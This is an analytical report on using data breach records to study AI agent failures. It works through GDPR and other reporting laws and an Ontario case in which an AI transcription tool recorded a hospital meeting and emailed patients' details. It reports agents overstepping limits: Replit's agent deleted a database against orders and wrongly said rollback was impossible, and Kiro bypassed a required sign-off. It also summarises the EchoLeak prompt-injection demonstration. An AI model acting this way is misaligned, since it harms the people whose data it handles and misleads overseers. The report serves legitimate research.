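# Data protection breach records as evidence about AI agent failures

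## What breach records are and what counts as an agent failure

Data protection laws in many countries require organisations to tell a public regulator when they lose, leak or wrongly alter information about people. In the European Union, this requirement comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), a yearly count by an international law firm, gives a figure of 443 reports a day across the European Economic Area and the UK in the year to 27 January 2026, up from 363 a day the year before. The figure is partly an estimate, because some regulators publish no numbers and the firm extrapolated for others. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (2026), the Dutch privacy regulator's annual report on breaches, gives 39,407 reports for 2025.

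Some of these reports now involve AI agents, systems that send email, edit records or run code on someone's behalf. Research on how agents fail in real use has mostly relied on public collections of incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two repositories built largely on media reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 487 records from security advisories, researchers' disclosures, press stories, court and regulatory records and other public sources. Such collections depend on what journalists notice and what researchers choose to publish. For example, one independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the registry's main analysis. The law requires breach reports, so regulators' files might correct some of that selection. The question is whether those files could serve as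 systematic evidence of how deployed agents fail.

### What the law means by a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to someone disclosing or accessing them without authority. EDPB's *Personal data breaches* (2025), a short guide from the board in which the EU's privacy regulators cooperate, sorts breaches into three kinds. An agent could cause any of them:

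- A confidentiality breach is an unauthorised or accidental disclosure of personal data, or access to them. Example: a customer-service agent attaches one customer's invoice to its reply to another.
- An integrity breach is an unauthorised or accidental alteration. Example: an agent tidying a clinic's files merges the records of two patients with the same name.
- An availability breach is a loss of access to personal data, or their destruction. Example: a coding agent deletes a database of customer accounts.

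A breach can happen without a hacker. Of the 39,407 Dutch reports for 2025, 25,189 fell in the category for letters and only 2,428 came from cyberattacks. Many of the breaches reported to regulators are ordinary clerical errors, and an agent doing clerical work can make the same errors.

The definition also excludes many agent failures because it covers only personal data. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, tried to fix a bug and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. However serious it was for customers, that outage belongs in a privacy regulator's records only if it cut someone off from personal data.

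### Who reports to whom, and in which document

The controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used, is responsible for reporting a breach. A processor, such as a software vendor, handles data on the controller's behalf. According to *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023), a processor that suffers a breach must tell the controller, and the controller must tell the regulator and, if the danger to people is high, those people too. The processor does not have to report to the regulator itself.

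A hospital that buys a scheduling agent will usually be the controller and the vendor the processor, so the report comes from the hospital, which may know less than the vendor about how the agent works. A fault in a widely used agent could also be counted many times. In 2024 one cyberattack on AddComm, a Dutch customer-communications company, produced 5,407 separate reports, because each organisation whose data AddComm held had to file.

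The chain leaves behind several documents, which differ in author, timing and readership.

| Document | Who writes it | When | What it is for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry | Controller | After every breach, even a harmless one | Lets the regulator check compliance | The controller, and the regulator on inspection |
| Notification | Controller | Within days of discovery, if the breach poses a risk | Lets the regulator assess the case and intervene | The regulator; seldom the public |
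| Notice | Controller | As soon as possible, if the risk is high | Lets people protect themselves | The recipients; the public too, where authorities publish the letters, as some in the US do |
| Decision | Regulator | After it has examined a case, sometimes years later | Records findings and any order, reprimand, fine or closure | The public in some cases |
| Statistics | Regulator | Usually once a year | Describes the flow of notifications | The public in most countries |

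A notification describes the nature of the breach, its likely consequences, the measures taken and, where possible, the number of people concerned. The controller may file it in stages, so the first version is written when the organisation understands the breach least. A notice is narrower and tells people in plain language what happened and what they can do, such as change a password. Either document may explain a technical cause, though that is not its purpose.

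Readers might hope to find a breach's cause explained in a regulator's decision, but decisions are scarce. Spain's regulator received 2,765 notifications in 2025 and referred eleven, about one in 250, for further investigation, according to apd.cat's *2,765 data breaches reported in Spain in 2025* (2026). The Dutch regulator mentions a single investigation that led to a fine in 2025. Most breaches will never produce a detailed public finding, partly because, as the EDPB points out, a breach can happen without anyone infringing the law. Decisions are also slow. DLA Piper records that the UK regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita in October 2025 over a breach from 2023, and the password manager LastPass in December 2025 over one from 2022. At that pace, a fine for something an agent did in 2026 might appear in 2028 or 2029, when the agent will probably be obsolete.

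Breach statistics cover every notification but record each one only by category. The Dutch report uses eight categories, including letters, email, cyberattacks, and lost devices or papers. An email that an agent sent to the wrong person could be counted in the same category as one that a clerk sent.

### What counts as an agent, and as a failure

Definitions of an AI agent vary, but most involve taking action. Wang and colleagues define an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons about it with a degree of autonomy and acts toward goals that a user has set. The Dutch regulator more simply describes agents as AI systems linked to other computer systems so that they can carry out actions automatically. For reading breach records, the workable definition is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal through tools, accounts or other access that someone has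 given it. This excludes a chatbot that only produces text for a person to read.

An agent failure is an event in which a deployed agent's own action has an effect that its user, its deployer or the people affected did not authorise.

The words "deployed" and "has an effect" exclude demonstrations. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send data out of a company without anyone clicking on the malicious content. Kumar and colleagues classify this case, EchoLeak, as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of a weakness rather than an agent failure. Kumar and colleagues contrast it with an event that does count as an agent failure. A month later, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to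 change nothing.

Authorisation is the harder part, because an agent can hold every technical permission it needs for an action that nobody wanted. Kiro, for example, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off that Amazon required for production changes. Where arrangements are looser, it may be hard to say afterwards what anyone had authorised. The Dutch government listed this among the risks of autonomous assistants in an answer to parliamentary questions, saying that it becomes less clear who is responsible for what the assistant does (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

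The definition includes the people affected because a user may approve of something they would object to. A sales manager may be happy for an agent to email everyone in an old customer file when the customers are not. A criminal's agent that steals data on command counts as an attack tool, not an agent failure, because it does what its operator deployed it to do. This distinction matters for reading the Dutch regulator's 2025 report, because its AI chapter is about criminals using AI for phishing, with agents as a coming refinement.

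An event can count as an agent failure even if an attacker triggered it, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that a company's agent reads and obeys. If no attacker triggered the event, it is a no-adversary failure. Kumar and colleagues' catalogue contains 92 no-adversary records, and in 87 of them a real party suffered a consequence.

### What the AI did in the event

Breach records that mention AI may describe quite different events, so the first step is to establish the AI's causal role. Kumar and colleagues sort their 487 records this way. The agent acted in 380, the AI was the target in 69, and a person acted on the AI's output in 36. In the remaining two, the source only elicited a response from a model. Classifying breach records requires a different fourth role, in which a person puts personal data into the AI.

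In the Replit deletion, the agent itself acted. If a thief breaks into an AI company's servers and copies users' conversations, the AI is the target. If a benefits officer posts a letter to an address that a model misread from a form, a person has acted on the model's output. If a hospital employee pastes a list of patients into a public chatbot to get a summary, a person has put data into the chatbot.

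The last example may well be a reportable breach, and a regulator might reasonably classify it as AI-related, but it is not an agent failure. The disclosure was complete once the employee submitted the list, and the chatbot then did what the employee asked. The breach would have been much the same if the employee had pasted the list into an online translation tool. Training staff or blocking the website would help prevent this kind of breach, but would not stop an agent from deleting records. A count of "AI breaches" that included both kinds could rise steeply even if agents behaved no worse than before.

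A single breach record can contain both an employee's disclosure and an agent's action. This would happen if the chatbot had access to the hospital's email and sent the summary to the wrong ward. Kumar and colleagues marked the causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records, even though they included only events with a supporting source.

### Five uses of evidence

Breach records can be used as evidence for at least five purposes, and the same set of records can serve one purpose well and another hardly at all.

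Proving that a type of failure occurs demands the least of breach records. One sound case is enough, however many others went unreported. But the account must be true, and a notification is the organisation's own account. A Dutch inspector describes an IT provider that kept too few logs to know what a ransomware attacker had taken, so it relied on what the attacker claimed. Some of its customers wrongly concluded that no data about their staff or clients had been taken. The inspector uncovered the error by asking for the forensic report.

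A second use of breach records is to explain how a failure happened, including what access the agent had, what someone had told it to do, and which safeguard was missing or did not work. This requires a narrative, and public sources often give little detail. For 390 of the Kumar team's 487 records, they did not describe how safeguards performed. Wang and colleagues also found that incident reports rarely document approval requirements or background execution consistently. A regulator can demand logs and contracts, which gives its files an advantage over press reports, at least when it does so.

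Aviation has relied on records of this kind for decades. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have sent voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, the US space agency. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* provides the report narratives with codes added by expert analysts, and warns that NASA does not verify the reports. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, calls the data very useful for identifying problems but says people commonly mistake them for a statistically valid dataset. Breach reporting has the advantage of being compulsory, but a company that reports a breach may prompt an investigation, whereas the FAA, the US aviation regulator, offers people who report limited immunity from enforcement.

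The third use is comparing types of failure, and this is where selection begins to distort the results. In the Kumar team's main group of records, the share with real harm was 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. Much of this gap appears to reflect how the failures were disclosed. Of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems, 33 came from events in actual use, compared with 7 of the 83 on assistants. The rest were mostly vulnerabilities and demonstrations disclosed by researchers, which almost never involve harm. When the team gave every group in its full catalogue the same mix of disclosure types, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Breach records would need a similar check, because the law and organisations' habits make some failures more likely to be reported than others.

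The fourth use, measuring a trend, requires that breaches enter the records in the same way over time. Dutch notifications rose from 25,694 in 2023 to 37,839 in 2024. Part of the increase came from the AddComm attack. In the same year, the regulator began to let more organisations report several breaches in one filing, and it received more reports afterwards. Nobody could tell from the totals alone how much more data had leaked.

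The fifth use is a rate, such as failures per thousand agents or per million tasks. This requires a nearly complete count of failures and a denominator, which is the number of agents, runs or hours of use that produced them. A poorly chosen denominator can be more misleading than a raw count. DLA Piper divides notifications by population and gets about 224 per 100,000 people in the Netherlands and 4 in Italy. Much of this 55-fold gap seems more likely to come from differences in reporting than from differences in how often organisations mishandle personal data, and dividing by population cannot remove those reporting differences. Even a crude ratio like this for agents would require knowing how many agents the reporting organisations use.

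## One regulator's file on an agent, read closely

Ontario's privacy commissioner has published a detailed account of case file HR24-00691, in which an AI transcription tool joined a hospital meeting through the calendar of a doctor who no longer worked there. The main source is the commissioner's 27 October 2025 letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, 2025). The public version leaves out the hospital's name, as Hannay reported in The Globe and Mail (*AI bot recorded doctors' meeting, sent patient info to current and former*, 2025).

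### How the tool got into the meeting

The physician left the hospital in June 2023. While he worked there, he had used his personal email address for the invitation to hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease, although hospital policy required a work address. The meeting's organiser did not take him off the invitation after he left, so it stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year. Closing his hospital email account did not remove the invitation because it had never been sent to that account.

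In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, which the hospital had not approved, on a personal device. The tool transcribes and summarizes meetings, and it can read a user's digital calendar and connect to Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams. On 23 September it used the link in the physician's calendar to join the virtual rounds and recorded them. The doctors discussed seven inpatients, and the transcript included their names, sex, diagnoses, treatment and medical notes.

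The hospital discovered the recording only because the tool emailed a summary and access to the transcript after the meeting. The recipient list had 65 people on it, but the number who received the email is less clear than most retellings suggest. When the hospital contacted them, 53 replied that they had either deleted the email or never received it, and the letter does not separate the two answers. The remaining 12 appear to have left the hospital. The trade publication HR Reporter misidentified the recipients as patients in its headline, *AI bot sends confidential info to Ontario hospital patients after recording doctors’ meeting*.

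The tool's email itself disclosed patient data, but without it the hospital might never have learned of the recording. A help page from before the event, University of Tennessee, Knoxville's *Otter.ai* (2023), lists automatic joining and automatic sharing as separate settings. A user could therefore keep the notes private and still have the tool join every meeting on their calendar. With those settings, Otter.ai could have recorded the same seven patients, and there might have been no breach report.

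### What the hospital and the commissioner did

The hospital cancelled the invitation so the tool could not join again, and told everyone on the list to delete the email. It also told staff to remove Otter.ai and similar tools from any device with access to hospital accounts. The former physician confirmed that he had removed hospital material from his own accounts and devices. The hospital also told him to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond to that instruction.

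On 17 December 2024, 85 days after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner. It wrote to five of the patients the same day. The other two had died. For one, the hospital sent the notice to an estate trustee. It found no trustee for the other, so it placed a copy in that patient's electronic record. In the letter, the commissioner did not comment on the 85 days between the meeting and the report.

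Over the following months the hospital used its network firewall to block AI transcription tools, rewrote its information technology policy and added AI to its privacy training. Much of this seems aimed at a different problem. The new training warns staff against "entering" patient data into unapproved tools, but nobody entered any data in this breach. The firewall works only on site, and new staff training would not have reached a man who had left fifteen months earlier. A more relevant clause in the revised policy tells staff to check the list of meeting participants for AI tools and remove any they find before discussing patients.

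The commissioner's office added eight recommendations, two of which address how the tool got in. The hospital should audit its offboarding process to verify that people who leave immediately lose all access, including calendar invitations. It should also enforce a "lobby" for every virtual meeting about patients, so the host must approve each participant by hand.

Two more recommendations deal with remaining copies of the data. The office wanted the hospital to ask Otter.ai directly to delete the data, and thought the hospital should have done so from the start instead of relying on the physician. It also wanted the hospital to delete the email from the hospital accounts of the 12 people who had not replied, and to follow up with any who had received it at an outside address. The rest concern the hospital's breach protocol, the use of personal devices, the governance of AI tools, and warnings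 to staff about penalties.

The office asked for an update by 27 January 2026. It made no finding that the hospital had broken the law and imposed no penalty. Ontario's health privacy law allows administrative penalties of up to $500,000 for organisations, according to *AI Scribes and Privacy Risks* (2026), a blog post by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

### How far the account can be trusted

Almost all of these facts came from the hospital. The letter introduces most of them with "You reported that" or "You advised that", and it mentions no logs, interviews or questions to the vendor. A reader can't tell whether the commissioner's office did more checking than the letter describes.

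The main facts are still fairly secure. The tool's email gave the hospital direct evidence of the recording, and the hospital admitted that it had mistakenly left the invitation in place. The explanation of the cause is harder to assess. The letter attributes the tool's access to "two critical security gaps", the personal address and the uncancelled invitation, but that passage lacks the usual "You reported that", so the diagnosis could be the hospital's or the commissioner's.

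The letter's biggest omission is the tool's configuration. It gives no version, subscription plan or settings, and it does not establish whether the physician chose automatic joining. Some later accounts fill this gap without showing a basis for their claims. *AI note taking*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, says someone on the invitation list "had enabled" Otter.ai to record the meeting automatically. Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, was more careful. In remarks that HR Reporter repeats, she said it was unclear whether the physician even realised that the tool had attended, or whether it had done the same at other meetings.

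It is also unclear how the tool got past the host. According to the letter, it recorded "without notice". That does not quite match the tests described in *An Uninvited Guest* (Vosburg, 2026), which Don Vosburg, a technologist at Carleton College in Minnesota, ran after a similar complaint there. In his tests, Otter.ai's bot announced itself, appeared in the list of participants and needed the host to let it in. He could record without alerting the others only by using a browser extension or Otter's website. If the tool behaved the same way in Ontario in 2024, either somebody admitted it or the meeting had no lobby, and in either case nobody acted on an unfamiliar name on the screen.

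A class-action complaint against the company, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), alleges that if the host also has an Otter account linked to the meeting software, the tool may join without asking anyone. The letter does not rule out that this happened here.

It is also unknown what Otter.ai kept. The complaint quotes the company's privacy policy of 1 September 2024, three weeks before the rounds. Under that policy, Otter trained its AI on de-identified audio recordings and on transcripts that might contain personal information. It stored personal information for "as long as necessary" for its purposes. Otter could therefore have kept and used a recording like this one under the policy. Thirteen months after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that anyone had asked the company to delete the recording.

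The file also doesn't show how common such events are. To the best of the hospital's knowledge, this was the only hospital meeting in the physician's calendar that the tool accessed, but that covers only one user at one hospital. According to Michigan Public's *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* (2025), the company said it had 25 million users and had processed more than a billion meetings since 2016. The same report describes complaints on Reddit about Otter joining meetings uninvited. It also describes a case in which the tool sent an AI researcher a transcript of what investors had said after he left their call, which ended a deal. The Ontario event was therefore probably not unique. Unusually, there is a rough denominator for a failure rate, but the rate can't be calculated without a count of failures.

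### Agent failure, configuration error or access-control failure

In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa writes that the tool "acted as an AI agent of the physician who had downloaded it". She bases this on what the software can do without direct user intervention: scan a calendar, join the meetings in it, transcribe and summarise them, and share the results. She describes the agent as attending the rounds without the physician after his departure.

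The timing supports her. The invitation had been in the physician's calendar for about fifteen months, and the hospital reported no other breach through it. Patient details leaked in the same month he installed the tool. A doctor who has moved on has little reason to click on his old hospital's meeting link, but software that joins every meeting in his calendar will join that one too. Old permissions that a person ignores can therefore become dangerous once an agent starts using them.

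Otter.ai counts as an agent, though a simple one, because an AI system can be an agent without showing much judgement. It is still fair to object to calling this autonomy, since nothing in the file shows the tool making a judgement. A simple script that opened every meeting link, recorded the sound and mailed the file to everyone invited would have exposed the same patients. The AI may have contributed only the transcript and the summary. This weakens the case as evidence about how more capable agents reason or plan.

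Lawyers who summarised the letter mostly blamed access control. Ariganello (2025), writing for the Canadian firm Deeth Williams Wall, says that the two security gaps "led to this breach". *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026), from the law firm Carters, likewise attributes the tool's access to two security failures. Despite its title, Mondaq's *When AI goes rogue* attributes the event to "a simple oversight". The argument is strong but incomplete. If the organiser had removed the physician from the invitation, the tool would have had no link to follow. The same gap would have let the physician himself listen in, with no AI involved.

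But a stale invitation explains only how the tool could enter the meeting, not why it recorded the discussion or sent it to a mailing list. The commissioner may also have emphasized access partly because the letter is addressed to the hospital, as the custodian of the patients' data, and so covers what a hospital can fix. None of the eight recommendations concerns Otter.ai's default settings.

The case for a configuration error rests mainly on Vosburg's tests. Recording began only if he started it or had earlier switched on automatic recording, and he concluded that "I made a choice at least once." He thinks similar incidents probably involve a person who granted a permission long ago and forgot about it. Otter makes a related argument in the US litigation, that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against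 AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). In August 2026 the judge let the main wiretapping and privacy claims go ahead and dismissed the computer-hacking claims, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The judge decided only whether the allegations were plausible, not who is responsible when a tool joins a meeting by itself.

We can call the Ontario breach the physician's error only if we know that he chose the settings, or at least had a real chance to choose them. An undated help page from the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, *Stop Otter.ai from joining meetings and sharing transcripts*, warns that Otter.ai shares transcripts by default. Vosburg also thinks that the defaults put convenience ahead of consent. If the physician just accepted them, much of the responsibility for the email lies with the company's design. The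 settings also may not always have worked as users expected. On a Zoom forum, Sally_Author (2024), in *Otter AI starts recording my calls*, complained that the tool was recording even though the account settings showed it as disabled. A Zoom employee guessed that a calendar connection was the cause and explained how to turn off automatic joining, but the user replied that this had not helped. This is a single unverified complaint, but it was made within weeks of the Ontario meeting.

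On balance, the event was an agent failure, and an access-control failure made it possible. Anyone coding the case would need to record both. Whatever the physician had selected, the tool's own actions exposed the patients' details, and neither the patients nor the hospital had authorised the recording or the email. No attacker was involved, so it was also a no-adversary failure. The software may not have malfunctioned, since everything in the file is consistent with it working as its maker intended.

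It is still unclear whether the physician also made a configuration error. His account settings and Otter.ai's logs from September 2024 could probably settle the question, but the letter mentions neither, and the hospital had left contacting the company to the physician.

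## Which agent failures the law requires to be reported

The Ontario hospital reported its breach under a provincial health privacy law. In the EU, the same event would have come under Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR, which set out when an organisation must report a breach and to whom. Many agent failures do not meet the conditions for reporting, so they will be missing from regulators' files even if every organisation obeys the law. Whether a failure must be reported depends on six questions.

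1. Did the event affect personal data? The term covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so a work email address counts. A company whose agent wrecks its source code or stock figures has nothing to report to a privacy regulator.
2. Was there a breach of security that led to the loss, alteration or exposure of the data?
3. Is the controller aware of it? The EDPB's guidelines place awareness at the point where the controller is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly before it reaches that point.
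4. How high is the risk to people? If the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk", the controller only has to document it. Otherwise it must tell the regulator. If a high risk is likely, it must also tell the people concerned.
5. Who must file? The controller must, even if a vendor's agent caused the breach.
6. By when? The regulator should hear within 72 hours of the controller becoming aware, where feasible, and a later report must give reasons for the delay. For telling individuals the GDPR sets no number of hours, only "without undue delay".

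The fourth question makes reporting the default, because a controller that doesn't report needs grounds for thinking that a risk is unlikely. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues give the example of a lost device. If the data on it are well encrypted, only the controller has the key and another copy exists, the controller does not have to tell anyone about the loss. If the encryption later turns out to be weak, the controller may have to report after all. A high risk is more likely when the data are sensitive, such as health data, when a lot of data is involved, or when the consequences for people are severe.

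### Whether an authorised agent's mistake is a breach of security

For agents, lawyers have the most room to disagree on the second question. Suppose a company lets an agent edit customer records and the agent deletes the wrong ones. Nobody broke in, and the agent used only the access the company had given it.

The company's lawyer could argue that the deletion was not a breach of security. In the GDPR's definition, the breach of security comes first and the loss of data results from it. If the loss itself counted as the breach of security, the words "breach of security" would add nothing to the definition. On this reading, the deletion is bad data handling that may infringe other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to keep data accurate, but the company does not have to report it.

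The stronger argument is that an accidental deletion is a breach even if the agent had permission to delete the data. The definition expressly includes accidental destruction, loss and alteration. The GDPR's security principle, which Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues quote, also obliges controllers to protect data against "accidental loss, destruction or damage", and an unwanted deletion is a failure of that protection. Regulators already treat clerks' misdirected letters as breaches, although the clerks are usually authorised to send letters, and the same reasoning should apply when an agent makes the mistake.

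The argument for reporting weakens as the agent's action gets closer to what the organisation chose. If a sales manager tells an agent to email everyone in an old customer file, the manager has decided to use the data that way. The mailing may be unlawful, but it is hard to call it a breach of security.

Other cases fall in between. If a manager tells an agent to "share the summary with the team" and it picks a mailing list that includes outsiders, this was probably an unauthorised disclosure, since nobody approved those recipients. The company could argue that it had left the choice of recipients to the agent. Vague instructions and broad permissions make that argument easier, so the organisations that supervise their agents least may have the best legal excuse for not reporting.

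### Five failures put to the test

Two of the best-known agent failures, at Replit and Amazon, happened outside the EU, and the GDPR probably did not apply to either. They still show how the GDPR would treat similar events.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database against instructions. The database belonged to an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building, and by his account it held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Executives' names and job details are personal data, so accidentally destroying them would count as a breach on the stronger reading of the definition. Lemkin's business would have been the controller, so it would have had to assess the risk.

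The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Briefly losing a set of business contacts poses little risk to the people in it, so under the GDPR the company would probably have to record the breach in its own register but not report it. If the database had held a clinic's only copy of its patients' files and the rollback had failed, the clinic would have had to tell both the regulator and the patients, even though the agent had behaved in the same way. The duty to report depends on the consequences for people, so a regulator's files may contain no record of an agent ignoring a direct order if someone repairs the damage quickly.

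The Amazon outage is an easier case, and probably did not have to be reported. Kiro took AWS Cost Explorer offline, a service that shows customers what they spend on cloud computing. Spending data mostly concern companies, and thirteen hours without them would be unlikely to harm anyone. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a hospital's loss of access to critical patient data may well put people at risk, even if it is short, whereas a media company that can't send its newsletter for a few hours probably has nothing to report. Amazon blamed the outage on misconfigured access controls, not on the AI. If the outage had cut off patients' data, that explanation would have made it easier to establish a breach of security.

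EchoLeak, the demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, is not reportable, because a weakness that nobody has used against real people's data is not a breach. If a criminal had used it to extract a company's files, there would have been little legal dispute that this was an unauthorised disclosure. But the company might not have noticed, because the attack required no click and might have shown employees nothing unusual. Each company using Copilot would have been the controller for its own data, but many would have depended on Microsoft to tell them about the breach.

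Wrong advice from an agent usually doesn't have to be reported, however much harm it does. If a bank's agent tells a customer the wrong deadline for a mortgage application and she loses the house, no personal data has been lost, altered or disclosed. It would be different if the agent had revealed part of another customer's file. Lawyers could disagree about an agent that records false information, such as marking a customer as in arrears when she is not. This could be seen as an unauthorised alteration of her record or as an inaccurate new entry, which the GDPR treats as a matter of accuracy rather than a breach.

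An agent that overwrites a correct bank account number or a patient's allergy accidentally alters personal data and puts the person at real risk. This is the most clearly reportable of the five failures, but it may also be the hardest to find. If nobody notices the change, the 72-hour reporting period never starts, because it begins only when the controller becomes aware of the breach. A change to a customer's preferred delivery slot would probably not be reportable, even if someone noticed it at once.

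### How other countries' laws change the result

California passed the first law requiring organisations to report data leaks, which took effect in 2003. Other countries have since written their own tests for when organisations must report a leak. The table compares six of these tests with the GDPR's. It covers the duty to tell a regulator and, where the two duties are linked, the duty to tell individuals.

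| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Effect on agent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Any personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Captures the same failures as the EU's current rules |
| US health data: HIPAA Breach Notification Rule | Impermissible acquisition, access, use or disclosure of unsecured health data, unless the organisation shows a low probability that it compromised the data | Individuals: 60 days after discovery. Regulator: the same for 500 people or more; otherwise 60 days after the end of the calendar year | Captures records sent to the wrong person; mostly misses deletion and alteration |
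| California: Civil Code, section 1798.82 | An unauthorised person acquires unencrypted data of a listed kind, such as social security numbers or medical information; no test of harm | Individuals: 30 days after discovery. Attorney General: 15 days after that notice, if it went to more than 500 residents | Captures larger leaks of listed data; misses deletion, alteration and most leaks of ordinary correspondence |
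| Canada: PIPEDA, section 10.1 | Loss, or unauthorised access or disclosure, through failed or missing safeguards, with a real risk of significant harm | As soon as feasible | Captures serious leaks and perhaps deletions; misses alteration and minor mistakes |
| Australia: Privacy Act, Part IIIC | Unauthorised access or disclosure, or a loss likely to lead to either, if serious harm is likely | As soon as practicable; up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | Misses deletion, alteration and leaks that the organisation contains in time |
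| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act, section 8, and the 2025 Rules | Any breach, including accidental alteration and loss of access; no risk threshold | First report without delay, details within 72 hours | Would capture nearly every failure involving digital personal data, including trivial ones |

Under India's rules, as published in November 2025, this duty begins after eighteen months, so records should start to appear in May 2027. Canada's PIPEDA is a federal law for private organisations, which is why the Ontario hospital's case fell under provincial law.

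These laws differ most in how they treat data that an agent damages but does not leak. If the clinic's agent merges two patients' files, the clinic must report it in the EU and the UK unless a risk to the patients is unlikely. India's definition covers the merger too. In California and Australia, the clinic would not have to report it unless somebody then saw the wrong patient's details, and the same is probably true under HIPAA and PIPEDA. A researcher who found no such mergers in the Australian records therefore could not conclude that Australian clinics' agents make fewer of them.

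Reporting thresholds matter most for small leaks. If an agent emails one customer's invoice to another, the breach may be reportable in the UK, which requires a report unless a risk to people is unlikely. The same email would seldom be reportable in Canada or Australia, where the tests require a risk of significant or serious harm. India would require a report whatever the risk. Records collected without a threshold would be more complete, but serious failures might be hard to find among many harmless ones.

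Some exceptions were probably written without AI agents in mind. Under HIPAA, there is no breach if a member of staff, or another person acting under the organisation's authority, looks at a record by mistake in good faith and the information is not shared further. A hospital might want to apply this exception when an AI agent opens the wrong patient's file, but an AI agent is not a person in HIPAA's sense, and it is unclear what good faith would mean for one. California has a similar exception for an "employee or agent" of the business, where "agent" has the older legal meaning of someone who acts for another.

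Deadlines affect what a record contains more than whether it exists. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, published US notification letters show that companies on average took the maximum time the law allowed before telling people. A company that reports after 60 days can draw on a finished investigation, including the agent's logs if it kept them. After 72 hours the investigation is often unfinished, and the report's account of the cause may stay wrong if nobody updates it.

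### The proposal to report only high-risk breaches

The EU may soon narrow its test for which breaches must be reported. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November 2025 and known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), controllers would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to result in a high risk. They would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72, and would file through a single EU entry point once it existed. The Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act separately, and the AI Act amendment in force since July 2026 does not change the GDPR's breach rules.

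According to a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, the higher threshold is meant to reduce the burden on controllers while still giving regulators the relevant information. Controllers would still have to document every breach internally. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

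The member states' draft position of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline but replaced the EU entry point with one in each country. Their final position, agreed on 21 October, also favours national portals, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Talks with the European Parliament can begin only when the Parliament has its own position, which seems unlikely to happen soon. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members had tabled to the privacy parts alone. On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused its negotiations after a split inside the EPP, its largest political group. For now, the 72-hour deadline and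 the lower threshold still apply.

If the proposal became law, regulators would no longer receive reports of breaches that pose some risk but not a high one. Many agent failures probably belong in that group, such as attaching an invoice to the wrong reply, merging two loyalty accounts, or knocking out a booking system for an afternoon. Failures involving health or bank data would be more likely to remain in the records, as would large thefts by attackers. The Ontario recording would probably still qualify, because it exposed the diagnoses of seven named patients. The records would therefore contain a larger share of severe events and, quite likely, of attacks, and failures that involve no attacker would become harder to see.

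How far the total would fall depends on how many of today's reports involve a high risk. Letters made up 64% of Dutch reports for 2025. If, for example, four in five of those fell below the new threshold and nothing else changed, the Dutch total would drop by about half. The actual drop could be much larger or smaller, since a misdirected letter from a hospital may well pose a high risk.

The change would also remove a check on controllers' judgement. At present, a controller that rates a breach as moderately risky tells the regulator but not the people affected. The regulator can disagree and order the controller to tell them. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe this as a second opinion that gives people more protection. Under the proposal, a controller that decided the risk was not high would tell nobody. The regulator would learn of the breach only from a complaint, a press report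 or an inspection of the controller's register. The evidence would still exist, but only in the private files of many thousands of organisations.

Parts of the proposal could improve the records that remain. An extra day might make first reports slightly better informed. The EDPB would draft a common reporting form and lists of circumstances in which a high risk is or is not likely. The lists could make controllers' decisions more uniform, but if they classed misdirected emails as low risk, a whole type of agent failure would disappear from the records.

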